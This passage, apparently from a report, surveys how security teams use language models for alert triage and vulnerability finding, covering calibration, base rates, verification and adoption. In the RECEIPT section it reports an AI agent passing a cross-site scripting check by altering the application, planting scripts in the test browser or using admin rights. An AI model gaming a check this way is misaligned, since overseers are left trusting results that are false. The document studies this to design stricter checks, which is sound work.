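Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$ and $N$ is the total. If the model in the example gives another 100 answers with 60% confidence and 60 are correct, the error is ½ × 0.20 + ½ × 0, or 0.10. A model that reports 70% confidence in every answer and is right 70% of the time gets a perfect score of zero, but its confidence doesn't help anyone choose which answers to check.

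Mezzi and colleagues could measure calibration only for GPT-4o, the only one of the three models whose token probabilities they could see. They multiplied the token probabilities in each extracted item to estimate the model's confidence in it, and found calibration errors ranging from 0.13 for attack methods to 0.28 for CVE numbers. Training the model on similar reports raised the calibration error for campaigns from 0.25 to 0.48.

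Most users see the confidence that a model states in its answer, not its token probabilities. Qian measured stated confidence and found errors between 0.53 and 0.94, with no improvement in GPT-6.1-Sol. For the two cheaper models, over 97% of the stated values were between 80 and 100, although at most about a third of the answers were correct. The strict answer key explains part of the gap, but even if all the relevant items missing from it counted as correct, only about 30% of the sampled items would be right. A team that checked only answers with a stated confidence below 80 would check fewer than 3% of the cheaper models' answers, and most of the answers it accepted would be wrong.

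Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) found in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* that models were most overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest. People who use a model's confidence to decide which answers to check could therefore check easy ones and let hard ones through unchecked. Lowering the temperature doesn't seem to reduce overconfidence. In *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026), models overestimated the security of code they had written by about the same amount at every temperature from 0 to 1.

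Agreement between repeated answers is a somewhat better guide to whether an answer is correct. Qian sampled five answers per passage and used the share that contained a particular name or CVE number as a measure of confidence. For CVE numbers, this reduced the calibration error from 0.84–0.94 to about 0.2, and it generally ranked correct answers higher. It was less reliable at the very top, where 11 of the first 13 attacker names in one ranking were wrong.

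Checking for agreement across repeated answers also can't detect a false statement in the report itself. In each of 45 reports, Qian inserted a sentence that wrongly connected a vulnerability to the attack. The two cheaper models accepted the false connection in 96% and 100% of cases, with stated confidence about as high as for the real vulnerability.

### Why most flagged alerts are false

Alerts are hard to judge because so few are real. Suppose a team gets 10,000 alerts, of which 20 are real, and a model classifies both real and harmless alerts with 99% accuracy. It would flag nearly all of the 20 real alerts but also about 100 of the 9,980 harmless ones, so only about one in six flagged alerts would be real.

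*The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) gives the general rule, a form of Bayes' theorem. The odds that a flagged alert is real are

$$\frac{\text{detection rate}}{\text{false alarm rate}}\times\frac{\text{real alerts}}{\text{harmless alerts}}=\frac{0.99}{0.01}\times\frac{20}{9980}\approx 0.2$$

or about one to five. A flag makes an attack 99 times as likely as before in terms of odds, but the odds were only one to 499 to begin with.

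Published tests contain a far higher proportion of real attacks. Jajodia and colleagues gave GPT-5 100 alerts, half of them real, and report that it judged 98% correctly. In the AWS test, 60% of the 794 cases were real. The agent detected 97.1% of those and correctly dismissed 73.4% of the harmless ones, so 84% of the cases it flagged were real. The table applies these rates to 10,000 alerts, 20 of them real, assuming that GPT-5 was equally accurate on real and harmless alerts.

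| Judge | Real alerts flagged | False alarms | Flagged alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% accurate on both kinds | 19.8 | 100 | 1 in 6 |
| GPT-5, 98% accurate | 19.6 | 200 | 1 in 11 |
| AWS's agent | 19.4 | 2,655 | 1 in 138 |
| Human analysts, midpoint of AWS's estimates | 17.5 | 2,495 | 1 in 144 |

The agent would do about as well as people on this measure. Begimher and colleagues say that the mix of cases in their test resembles the alerts AWS handles, which is plausible if other tools have already removed most of the harmless ones. To use such results, a team has to know what share of the alerts reaching the model are real.

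Small tests also can't measure false alarm rates precisely. A model that correctly dismisses all 50 harmless alerts in a test could have a false alarm rate of up to about 6%, or 600 false alarms in this example. Still, a list in which one alert in six is real is much better than one in which only one in 500 is, provided people read everything on the shorter list.

### Closing alerts automatically

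In the example, the 99% accurate judge would close about 9,880 alerts, of which 0.2 on average would be real. At 10,000 alerts a day, it would wrongly close one real alert every five days on average. The share of real alerts that the judge closes is a better measure of its safety than the share of closed alerts that are harmless. The latter would be over 99.99% here, but it would still be 99.8% for a program that closed every alert without looking.

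In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, 1,247 alerts from a recorded test network, 225 of them caused by an attack. The model could search the logs before deciding. It wrongly closed between 40% and 70% of the attack alerts, depending on which of five common ways of organizing an agent's work was used. The best of the five raised almost no false alarms, so an analyst who looked only at the flagged alerts would have seen very few mistakes.

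Many of these errors followed searches that found nothing. One type of agent closed 99% of attack alerts when all its searches came back empty, but 30% when at least one returned records. An empty result may only mean that the agent searched for the wrong name or the wrong hour. Asking the model to review its own decisions made the results worse. In one setup, the review corrected 16 decisions but made 79 correct ones wrong. A majority vote over three investigations sent the fewest alerts to analysts, 8.5%, but missed 54% of the attack alerts. A team might mistake the short list for a success, although 18% of all the alerts were real. With the same model, a more structured workflow missed 3% of the attack alerts.

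An attack can set off many alerts, so closing half of them does not necessarily mean missing the attack. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) therefore counted an attack as lost only if no alert about it remained. In a simulation of a large company's network, Gemini models removed 90% of the false positives but lost 31% to 44% of the attacks that reached them.

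Canale then limited which alerts the model could close. A fixed rule sent alerts with a high risk score straight to analysts, and the model could close others only if its stated confidence was at least 90%. Under these rules, Gemini 4 decided on 25 attacks in three simulations and lost none, but it lost four in three new simulations. The rules account for much of the first result, because 80% of the detected attacks reached analysts regardless of the model's decision.

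These results favor letting a model sort the alert queue or add information to alerts before letting it close any. An analyst can correct a false alarm in minutes but may never look at a closed alert again. If the model does close alerts, fixed rules should prevent it from closing the most dangerous kinds.

A team can check a random sample of closed alerts, but this is only useful for detecting a model that closes many real ones. Suppose analysts recheck 100 closed alerts a day in the example above. If the model closes 40% of real alerts, they will find a missed one about every 12 days. If it closes 1%, they will find one about every 500 days, which is too rare to confirm that the model is as good as it seems. Simulated attacks give a faster answer because the team knows how many there are, but they cover only the kinds of attack that someone thought to include. Canale's complete system kept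 about 60% of the attacks in the main simulations, but detected only 17% of attacks of types that had not been used to tune it.

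## Checking a model's claim by independent means

A security team can use a model that is often wrong, as long as they independently check its claims before acting on them. An independent check is a test whose result does not depend on a model's judgment, such as running a program to see if it crashes. With such checks, the model only has to be right often enough to make testing worthwhile. But they help only with claims the team can test, and a successful test usually confirms only part of what the model said.

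| Claim | Independent check | Still open after a successful check |
|---|---|---|
| A package or CVE number exists | Look it up in the registry or catalog | Whether the package is safe, or the CVE relevant |
| An account failed to log in 286 times | Run the query on the log | Whether an attacker was responsible |
| An input corrupts a program's memory | Run the program under a sanitizer and look for a crash | Whether an attacker could supply that input |
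| A patch removes a flaw | Confirm that the exploit fails with the patch and works again without it | Whether other inputs trigger the flaw, and whether the program still does its job |
| The design lets users do something they shouldn't | Ask the people who know the intended behavior | Whether they had considered this case |

A sanitizer is a set of checks that a compiler builds into a program so that it stops and reports an error when it misuses memory. Sanitizers make memory errors the easiest vulnerabilities to confirm. A program with a path traversal flaw returns a file from outside the intended folder without crashing or reporting an error, so a tester has to decide in advance what would count as a violation. For example, the tester can put a marked file outside the folder and check whether the program returns its contents.

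No program can perform the last check in the table. Three of the five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in curl's Mythos scan were documented behaviors, and running the code would not have revealed that.

### From past fixes to tested findings

*The History Is the Detector*, the IBM paper with the ten identical scans of Pillow, describes a five-step system that combines most of these checks.

In the first step, IBM's software went through 19,325 high-severity CVEs from 2022 to 2026, found the code change that fixed the flaw for 2,710 of them, and used models to turn these changes into 1,033 rules. One rule is based on thirteen CVEs in Python projects, in which text from outside the program reached a command shell without proper quoting. Each rule lists the operations to look for and the condition that makes them dangerous. It must not include the safety check that the fix added, or it would find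 repaired code instead of vulnerable code.

Next, an ordinary program parses the target's code and lists every place that calls one of the named operations. A filter then removes the places that simple tests show are harmless. Both steps give the same output every time. Across 15 targets, the filter cut the list from about 745,000 candidates to 293,000.

In the third step, a model reviews the remaining candidates in small batches. It follows the data through the code, looks for anything that makes the operation safe, and gives a verdict with evidence from the code.

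In the fourth step, execution, an agent builds the target in an isolated environment and tries to trigger each finding. It looks for a crash, a sanitizer report or another sign that fits the type of flaw. The system resets the environment before the next test. A model writes these tests, but the evidence comes from the running program. In the last step, an agent writes a patch and tests it against the exploit.

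IBM used the first four steps on 14 programs. The model reviewed 173,724 candidates and reported 2,933 distinct findings, with these results:

| Result | Findings |
|---|---|
| Runtime evidence, such as a crash | 644 |
| An argument from the code but no runtime evidence | 382 |
| Rejected as harmless or not exploitable | 1,099 |
| Not yet tested | 808 |

Of the 2,125 findings that reached the execution step, 644 (30%) have runtime evidence, and 52% were false or harmless as far as IBM could tell. Of the 644, 224 have a working proof of concept and 62 meet the paper's strictest standard for an exploitable flaw. Results differed greatly between programs. In PyTorch, a machine-learning library, 95 of 195 tested findings have runtime evidence, compared with four of 162 in the image-processing software ImageMagick and none of 22 in guava, a Java library.

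### Why "could not be tested" needs its own category

Of the 808 findings still to be tested, 704 are in the FreeBSD operating system. If testing produces runtime evidence for the 808 as often as it did for the tested findings in the same programs, about 270 will have it. A team would therefore discard those 270 if it classed all the untested findings as "not exploitable", and would accept about 540 claims without such evidence if it classed them all as confirmed.

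More computing time would reduce this backlog, but some findings are hard to test at all. The program may need components that the team can't install, or the flaw may appear only on a particular platform. *The History Is the Detector* treats such cases as unverified rather than harmless, so that a failed installation isn't mistaken for evidence that the program is secure.

The 1,099 rejections are less certain than the 644 confirmations. A model reviews the findings again before the tests begin, and the paper doesn't separate findings that the model rejected from those that failed the tests. A failed attempt to trigger a flaw is also weaker evidence than a successful one, because the agent may have tried the wrong input.

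### Testing a patch from both sides

An exploit that fails after a patch may have failed for another reason, such as the test server being down. Running the exploit again without the patch, as IBM's system does, rules that out.

IBM says this test also keeps a broken build from passing as a fix, but that is true only if something other than the patch broke the build. If the patch itself prevents the program from starting or deletes the affected feature, the exploit fails with the patch and works again without it, so the patch passes. To rule this out, a team also has to run the project's ordinary tests on the patched program. The exploit test also covers only the exploit at hand, so a different input might still reach the flaw.

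In a small trial, the system wrote patches for 23 findings, with a median of eight changed lines, and all 23 passed their tests. IBM relied on the patching agent's own record of the test results and did not rerun the tests. Only 11 of the findings were in an independent project, OpenAI's Python library, and the rest were in two practice programs. However, the paper's results for the 14 programs list no finding with runtime evidence in OpenAI's library, so the 11 may come from a separate scan.

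Many benchmarks use a similar rule, accepting a proof of concept if it crashes the program before the official patch is applied but not after. *SEC-bench Pro* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested rules of this kind on flaws in web browsers and the Linux kernel, and found that they accept some invalid proofs of concept and reject some valid ones. For example, they can wrongly reject a proof of concept when an agent reaches the same vulnerability by a route that the official patch did not close. The patched program still crashes, so the proof of concept fails the test even though it has exposed an incomplete patch.

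Lee and colleagues instead had a model read the records from running each proof of concept on the vulnerable, patched and latest versions of the program. The model's precision was 99.1% and its recall was 97.2%. It did better than a fixed rule, but it was interpreting evidence from real executions.

### Rules first, then a model to sort the results

The most common way to combine the two kinds of tool is to let a rule-based scanner raise alerts and a model dismiss the false ones. *Sifting the Noise* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) tested this on 2,740 small Java programs, about half of which contained a planted flaw. At least one of four scanners raised an alert on 98.3% of the harmless programs. One of these programs stores a user's input and a fixed text side by side and later uses only the fixed text. Two scanners failed to distinguish the two and reported command injection.

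The best setup, an agent using Claude Sonnet 4, reduced the share of harmless programs with an alert to 6.3%. But it also dismissed 314 of 1,411 real flaws, or 22%. Almost all of these errors involved a few types of weakness:

| Type of weakness | Real flaws dismissed |
|---|---|
| Cross-site scripting (an attacker's script runs in another user's browser) | 0.4% |
| SQL injection | 1.1% |
| Command injection | 2.4% |
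| Missing security setting on a cookie | 50% |
| Weak cryptography | 77% |
| Weak hashing | 85% |

The agent was good at following data through a program, but it tended to dismiss alerts about outdated algorithms as best-practice issues rather than real flaws. A team could therefore let the model dismiss only alerts about cross-site scripting and injection. The agent dismissed about seven of the 686 real flaws of those types in the test. People would still have to review the other alerts.

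On 50 alerts from real Java projects, the setups varied in how readily they dismissed alerts. One with GPT-5 recognized 93% of the false alarms, but 30% of the alerts it dismissed were real. One with a DeepSeek model never dismissed a real flaw but recognized only 39% of the false alarms. The sample is small and the models date from 2025, so the exact rates matter less than the risk that a list of alerts can look better because real flaws were dismissed.

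The other drawback of this arrangement is that the model receives only what the rules match. Of the 21 known vulnerabilities in IBM's copy of Pillow, eight never reached the model because IBM had no rule for that type of weakness.

Sometimes sorting alerts doesn't require a model either. In the alert test by Tsegai and colleagues, two detection rules about invalid web requests raised 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. Passing on every alert from those two rules would have caught 98% of the attack alerts with no false alarms. The researchers' best system, which used four cooperating agents, caught 97% and raised about a dozen false alarms. Nobody could have known this before seeing which alerts were attacks, and on another network the same two rules might fire mostly on harmless mistakes. But a team with a record of past alerts can check whether simple rules like these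 would work before paying for a model.

### A model first, then rules from its discoveries

*LLMs are great at finding bugs, terrible at finding them twice* (2025), a short blog post, recommends using the model to look for new problems and having engineers turn each discovery into a fixed rule. For example, a model might report in seven of ten runs that developers build database queries by joining pieces of text with user input. A rule for that pattern will match every time and costs far less to run. The post acknowledges that models often rely on context that is hard to express in a rule, and that someone has to maintain the rules.

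Turning a model's judgments into filters, as IBM does for some of its filters, can also make the model's mistakes recur. In one experiment, a model judged 979 candidates, and an agent turned recurring harmless patterns into filters that removed 261 of the 814 supposed false positives. The agent could not keep a filter that removed any candidate the model had flagged or left undecided. This rule stops filters from removing flaws that the model recognized, but not those it wrongly called harmless. On Pillow, the filter removed two real vulnerabilities in all ten runs. The paper doesn't identify the cause. An error in a filter will recur in every scan until someone corrects it, whereas a model might not repeat the same error in its next run.

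### Rules and models side by side

A team can also run both kinds of tool on the same code and keep all the findings. In IBM's comparison on the encryption library wolfSSL, its own system, which starts from rules, found 35 of 64 known vulnerabilities when it combined the results from two models. Agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Visa, which don't use IBM's rules, found 22, 15 and 3. All the systems together found 43, so the other three added eight vulnerabilities and up to about 100 more findings to read. The systems used different models, so the experiment can't show how much of the difference is due to the rules.

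One of the flaws that every system missed was the reuse of a number that the encryption method allows only once. No single line of code is wrong. The error appears only when someone compares successive messages, whereas IBM's rules describe dangerous operations at one place in the code.

A team that runs two tools in parallel has to decide what to do when they disagree. Keeping only the findings they agree on can discard almost everything, even if both tools are deterministic. In *The Illusion of Safety*, Mahmud, Sikder and colleagues (2026) checked thousands of short C++ programs with sanitizers and with a bounded model checker, which uses logic to examine all possible inputs up to a set limit. (The "model" here is a mathematical description of the program, not a language model.) Among the programs that both tools received, the sanitizers flagged 657 and the model checker flagged 1,280,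 but only 120 appeared on both lists. Sanitizers detect errors only on the inputs that someone runs, while the model checker also covers inputs that the tests never include, so a disagreement between them is no sign that either is wrong.

Agreement between similar tools can also mislead. Three of the four scanners in the study by Xiong and Zhang raised false alarms on the same 710 harmless programs, because they simplify code in similar ways.

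### Prepared queries in the Oslo alert study

Searching the logs is the nearest equivalent, for alerts, to running a program. In *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*, Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2026) tested how much prepared queries help a model judge an alert. They invented an alert containing only the words "Suspicious behaviour" and paired it with 30 minutes of recorded web server logs, taken either from an attack that included password guessing or from a quiet period.

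In the basic version, the model received the alert and a statistical overview of the network logs, then answered "malicious", "benign" or "uncertain". In the full version, the model first chose up to four prepared queries and could add one of its own. It also had to search the server's text logs for keywords. Ordinary software ran the searches, limited them to the relevant period and allowed no changes to the data. The model then summarized the results in one step and gave a verdict in another. It could also ask for a second round of searches.

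The researchers ran each version 100 times per model on each set of logs. The table gives the share of correct verdicts.

| Model | Attack, overview only | Attack, with queries | Quiet period, overview only | Quiet period, with queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0% | 94% | 14% | 89% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0% | 81% | 100% | 52% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3 30B | 0% | 95% | 63% | 85% |

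The models recognized the attack in an average of 93% of runs with queries and in none without them. Without queries, GPT-5-mini always answered "uncertain", Claude did so in 99 of 100 runs and Qwen in 65, apparently because they lacked the evidence to decide. Only Gemma always answered "benign", and it gave the same answer for the quiet period. These figures contradict the paper's claim that all the models called the attack benign without queries.

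The improvement therefore came mainly from access to evidence. The text logs contained 286 failed logins for a single user, and the basic version never searched those logs. An analyst can confirm the number by running the search again, but the conclusion that someone was guessing passwords remains a judgment.

The study provides little evidence about other attacks, because its 800 runs on the attack logs, with and without queries, all concern one incident. They measure how consistently the models handle that case. The instructions also named repeated login failures as something to look for and suggested searching for the word "failure", which suited this attack well. An attack that none of the prepared queries covers would be a harder test. GPT-5-mini detected the attack every time, but it also called every quiet period "uncertain", which would have left all of those alerts to the analysts.

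### Exploits that succeed for the wrong reason

An agent that can see and influence a check may pass it without finding a real flaw. *RECEIPT* (Lyu, Shieh and colleagues, 2026) reports this for cross-site scripting, where the obvious check is to open the page in a browser and see whether the script runs. The agent, which used Claude Opus 4.6, also had access to the application's code, its server and its administrator accounts. It sometimes made the script run in ways an attacker could not have, by changing the application itself, placing the script directly in the test browser, or using rights that no ordinary attacker would have.

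The researchers tested the agent on 27 applications, using increasingly strict checks. Each row of the table adds a condition to the one above it, except the second row, which replaces the agent's own verdict.

| Check | Reports accepted | Real flaws | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent judges its own test | 11 | 5 | 45% |
| The script must run in a browser | 111 | 10 | 9% |
| The test uses a fresh copy of the application | 67 | 13 | 19% |
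| The exploit can use only web requests and ordinary user actions | 32 | 14 | 44% |
| Attacker and victim have separate accounts with realistic rights | 14 | 14 | 100% |

The browser check let through ten times as many reports as the agent's own judgment did, and a much smaller share of them were real, even though the check looks stricter. This is probably because the agent kept trying until it passed the check, and cheating was often the easiest way to pass. The later conditions removed those shortcuts. The number of real flaws also rose, from 10 to 14, but with only one test of 27 applications, the increase could be due to chance.

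An AI agent can trigger a real crash and still explain it wrongly, and a developer who trusts the explanation may repair the wrong code. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries*, therefore check the crash and the explanation separately. Software first reruns every claimed crash on four fresh pairs of virtual machines. A model then compares the agent's explanation with the records of the crash. A report counts only if the crash happens again in at least one rerun and the explanation fits the records. The model rejected all 30 reports that combined a real crash with a wrong explanation.

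A check can also miss a real vulnerability, as the broken React2Shell exploits did. Before taking an exploit's failure as evidence that a system is safe, a tester should confirm that the exploit works on a system known to be vulnerable.

### A second model as reviewer

Models review claims well when they can compare them with a known answer. In *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026), a model judged whether findings matched publicly known vulnerabilities, and it agreed with two experts on 48 of 50. *CheckerBench* (2026), which tests agents that write rules for static analysis, used Claude Opus 5 to judge the rules and their warnings. The model agreed with the majority of three human reviewers in 556 of 600 cases. For part of this work, it could see both the vulnerable code and the official fix. A team that scans its own code for unknown flaws has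 no such answer.

Language models can miss many errors when they review a model's output. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and text that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. Two reviews by Claude in fresh sessions together found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by another company's model found 56.7%. The mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside model, so the gain may come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. Song also could not verify the records of the Claude reviews, and most of the errors were unrelated to security.

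Models from different companies also make some of the same mistakes. Song cites earlier research in which two models that both got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. More accurate models had more errors in common. If two independent reviewers each accepted 10% of false findings, they would both accept 1%. If the second instead accepted 60% of the false findings that the first accepted, they would both accept 6%. This example only illustrates how much shared errors can reduce the benefit of a second reviewer, because the 60% comes from a different kind of task.

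Checking a model's decision against new evidence seems to work better than having the model review it again. Tsegai and colleagues tested a method in which a model checked its own decisions by writing and answering questions, which corrected 25 decisions but made 132 correct ones wrong. In their self-review test, the model made 74 of its 95 changes without any new record from the logs. Their own system leaves the final decision to a separate agent, which receives the proposed verdict, the objections to it and the evidence, and can request more searches. That agent corrected 31 wrong verdicts and reversed no correct ones, although it ran on the same kind of model. Starting a fresh session probably doesn't explain the improvement by itself, since doing so in Song's experiment raised Claude's score by only 1.5 percentage points, which could be chance.

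### When the answer is "nothing found"

A working exploit can confirm a flaw in a program, but none of the tests in the table can confirm that a program is free of flaws. The strictest check in *RECEIPT* accepted no false reports in any of the experiments. Yet when Lyu and colleagues ran the system on 45 application versions with a known cross-site scripting flaw, it recovered that flaw in only 36% of them. It confirmed no flaw at all in 23 versions, so a user would have received an empty report for each, even though all 23 were vulnerable.

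Researchers can estimate how often a scanner misses flaws only by testing it on known flaws. *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (2026) acknowledges that its list of vulnerabilities is "incomplete by construction" because it contains only reported and confirmed cases. If unreported flaws are harder to find, a scanner's true recall is lower than its measured recall.

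Bounded model checking comes closest to confirming that certain errors are absent, because it covers all inputs up to its limit. Mahmud and colleagues gave it 8,918 solutions to programming contest problems, with a time limit of 60 seconds each:

| Result | Programs |
|---|---|
| No violation within the limit | 1,501 (17%) |
| Violation found | 2,058 (23%) |
| Out of time | 3,036 (34%) |
| Could not process the code | 2,323 (26%) |

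The tool followed loops for only ten repetitions, so a program that overwrites memory on the eleventh could still pass. It also checked for only certain kinds of error. Its results were inconclusive for 60% of the programs, even though contest solutions are tiny compared with commercial software. A report that listed only violations would have made those programs appear free of errors.

Log searches have the same weakness. In the alert tests by Tsegai and colleagues, agents wrongly closed 602 attack alerts, and in 211 of those cases none of their searches had returned any records. The researchers' own system may close an alert only if it has evidence of harmless activity or has searched thoroughly enough, though a model still decides what counts as thorough.

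A team can replace "nothing found" with narrower statements that it can check. The harness's records show which files an agent opened and which searches it ran. An analyst can test an empty search by running it for an event known to be in the log. If that search also returns nothing, there is a problem with the query or the log. A team can also plant flaws in a copy of its program and count how many the scanner finds. This test has the same limits as testing alert handling with simulated attacks.

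## How security staff decide what to rely on

Security teams don't have time to check everything a model produces, so they have to decide which outputs to use as they are, which to check and which to ignore. Trust calibration means matching how much one relies on a tool to how reliable it is for the task. It is separate from confidence calibration, which is a property of the model. Analysts can use an overconfident model well if they know where it tends to fail.

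### Relying too much and too little

Analysts can rely on a model too much, by accepting wrong answers, or too little, by rejecting right ones. *Trusting the Tool* describes how overreliance leads people to follow bad advice or to overlook a problem because the tool didn't flag it. Underreliance often starts when false alarms lead people to ignore a tool.

*From Text to Trust* (2025) measures overreliance as the share of a model's wrong answers that a person accepts, and underreliance as the share of its right answers that the person rejects. Suppose a model judges 100 alerts and gets 90 right. An analyst who accepts every verdict has the worst possible overreliance score, 100%, but is still right 90% of the time. An analyst who investigates each alert from scratch may avoid the model's errors but have time for only 30 alerts. The better approach depends on how much harm the errors would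 do and how long it takes to find them.

### What one real finding costs

If checking a report takes $c$ hours and a share $p$ of the reports are real, a team has to check $1/p$ reports on average to find a real one. The cost of one real finding is therefore

$$\frac{c}{p}$$

If each report takes one hour to check and precision is 20%, staff spend an average of five hours for each correct report they find. The table shows how this figure changes with precision and checking time.

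| Time per check | 5% precision | 20% precision | 80% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 1 h 40 min | 25 min | 6 min |
| 1 hour | 20 h | 5 h | 1 h 15 min |
| 8 hours | 160 h | 40 h | 10 h |

Checking a model's findings is worthwhile if a real finding is worth more than the time it takes to get one. A flaw that lets strangers take over a public server might be worth weeks of work, so a team would gladly spend 20 hours to find one. A missing security setting worth two hours of work doesn't justify one-hour checks at 20% precision, but it does justify five-minute checks even at 5%. Faster checks can also help more than a better model. Raising precision from 20% to the maximum of 100% cuts the checking time per real finding to a fifth, while shortening each check from an hour to five minutes cuts it to a twelfth.

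The formula assumes that true and false reports take equally long to check. The curl maintainers found that refuting a false report can take much longer than confirming a real flaw with a working demonstration. If confirming takes one hour and refuting takes three, then at 20% precision each real finding comes with four false reports, and checking all five takes 1 + 4 × 3 = 13 hours.

A similar calculation shows when to skip the check. If a model's output is wrong with probability $q$ and acting on a wrong output wastes $L$ hours, using it unchecked wastes $qL$ hours on average. If a log search is wrong 5% of the time and each error wastes ten minutes, the average loss is 30 seconds, so only a quick glance is worthwhile. If wrongly closing an alert leads to 1,000 hours of cleanup, even a 1% error rate means an average loss of ten hours per alert. These invented figures show why the same analyst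 might sensibly trust a model to search logs but not to judge alerts.

### What practitioners hand over

Practitioners seem to follow this logic, at least in what they write online. *Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break* (Nath, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 892 Reddit posts from December 2022 to September 2025 about language models in security operations centers, the teams that watch an organization's systems and respond to alerts. The table compares all the uses people discussed with those they said they had adopted. A post could mention several uses.

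| Use | Share of posts about uses | Share of posts about adopted uses |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting alerts and responding to incidents | 43% | 18% |
| Writing scripts and log searches | 27% | 28% |
| Reports and documentation | 26% | 26% |
| Analyzing threats | 17% | 6% |

People talked most about using models for alerts but more often adopted them for scripts and reports. An analyst can run a script to see whether it works. A bad draft of a report does no harm until someone sends it, but reports are harder to check than they look. Google's analysts saved little or no time by editing a model's incident summaries instead of writing their own.

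The posts also describe several degrees of autonomy. Many analysts use a model as a partner for testing ideas during an investigation. Others let it assess alerts and propose actions that a person must approve. One team lets a model handle frequent, low-impact alerts and pass on only the unusual ones. Only five posts describe fully automatic handling of whole classes of routine tasks. In one of them, a security chief says the system can disconnect computers and disable accounts without asking. The posts show how much autonomy some people are willing to give these systems, but they don't show how often the systems make mistakes, so they aren't evidence that this autonomy is safe.

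Opinions about reliability were mostly negative (55 of 58), while opinions about efficiency were mostly positive (54 of 64). Hallucination came up in 25 posts and varying output in only four. One reason may be that people who ask a question only once don't see the answer vary.

In ten posts, people complained about having to check and correct language models' output. One person's team had replaced its automation software with a language model tool and now spent nearly four times as much effort correcting the tool as dealing with incidents. By contrast, a senior analyst reported that the average time to assess an alert had fallen from about 45 minutes to less than two minutes. In eleven posts, people preferred conventional automation for tasks it already handles well.

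Nath and colleagues could not verify the jobs of the Reddit users whose posts they studied, and Reddit users tend to be more interested in new technology than their coworkers. The posts also predate the current models. Even so, among posts about adoption, the share written by people already using a model rose from 27% to 58% between the second and third of three roughly equal periods.

### Forty-five analysts and their questions

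Records of actual use show a similar pattern. *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) examined 3,090 queries that 45 analysts at the security company eSentire sent to GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. In 31% of the queries, analysts wanted help with computer commands, usually to learn what a command they had found during an investigation would do. Another 22% asked for help with writing, such as "make this better", and 11% concerned code, scripts or search patterns.

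Conversations were mostly short, and 57% of the 532 with more than one query had only two. Use was very uneven among the 45 analysts. One sent about 600 queries, while 34 were light users. By early 2024, most queries came from people who had used the model in earlier months, so for some analysts it had become a routine tool.

Singh and colleagues conclude that analysts used GPT-4 to understand evidence and made the decisions themselves. The queries support this, but the analysts had little alternative. GPT-4 had no access to the company's systems or the internet, and analysts were not allowed to give it confidential data, so it could explain a suspicious command but rarely had enough information to judge the incident. If it had been connected to their logs, analysts might have asked it for verdicts.

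The researchers did not score GPT-4's answers for correctness, so it is unclear whether the analysts' trust matched its accuracy. Almost all of the analysts had three to five years of experience, which should help them spot a wrong explanation of a command on the screen. But people mostly ask about commands they don't recognize, and a wrong explanation of an unfamiliar command may look as convincing as a right one.

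### From skepticism to regular use

Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues (2026), in *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations*, followed one company's operations center as it introduced language models. Two doctoral students joined the center for six months in 2025, first observing the staff and then handling alerts themselves. With the staff, 18 of whom took part in the study, they developed three tools: one wrote searches in the security vendor's query language, one drafted reports on the causes of an incident, and one looked for computers that had stopped reporting to the security software. The tools ran small models on the company's own infrastructure, partly because analysts could not put alerts into ChatGPT.

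The search tool worked poorly at first. The researchers had given it examples from the vendor's website and one of their own, about repeated login failures. It produced worse searches for requests that their own example didn't cover. It also had no convenient way to take in alert details, so it filled search fields with generic or invented values. Analysts said the tool disrupted their work, and they had similar complaints about the vendor's own AI search tool.

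The researchers then added a separate window for pasting in log entries and asked the analysts for examples of searches from their daily work. The analysts were busy and contributed few until the center's director told them to. Once the model had these examples, analysts used the tool more often and found it much less disruptive. Better information for the model apparently helped most, since the reported improvements did not involve a more powerful model.

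Personal introductions also mattered. *Non-Disruptive Disruption*, a companion paper by Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues about the same fieldwork, describes how a respected insider vouched for the students. Early on, mentioning this person's name was often enough to get a request approved. Later, staff dealt with the students directly. An introduction like this gets people to try a tool, but it is not evidence that the tool's answers are right.

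Analysts treated the tools' output as provisional. They asked whether they could quickly compare it with what they already knew, whether similar inputs gave similar results, and whether the tool saved more effort than it took to check. The last question is an informal version of the cost calculation above. Comparing results from similar inputs reveals answers that vary but not errors that recur, such as Claude's false SQL injection report in Snyk's benchmark.

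As a safeguard against invention, the model in the incident report tool was instructed to copy details from the incident record and to write "Not available in provided data" instead of guessing. Analysts' opinions of the tool improved as the researchers revised it, and one recruit began investigations with it.

A month after the students left, two of the three analysts they asked said the tools were still in use. This is modest evidence from one company. The researchers had built the tools themselves, and they judged success by use and comments rather than by whether the answers were correct. Some of the praise is also a little worrying, because it describes situations in which the user is poorly placed to notice a mistake. One analyst said the tool "helps with things I don't know", and a recruit who starts an investigation from a model's account of the cause may not look for another.

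### Explanations that inform and explanations that persuade

Many products come with explanations of their output that are meant to earn trust. In *Too Much to Trust?*, Rastogi, Pant and colleagues (2025) surveyed 248 people who work in security operations and interviewed 24 about such explanations. Participants said they would accept less accurate output if the explanation seemed relevant and gave evidence. One analyst argued that extra information that was only 60% accurate would still save time in about 60% of cases, and that analysts would learn from experience which ones.

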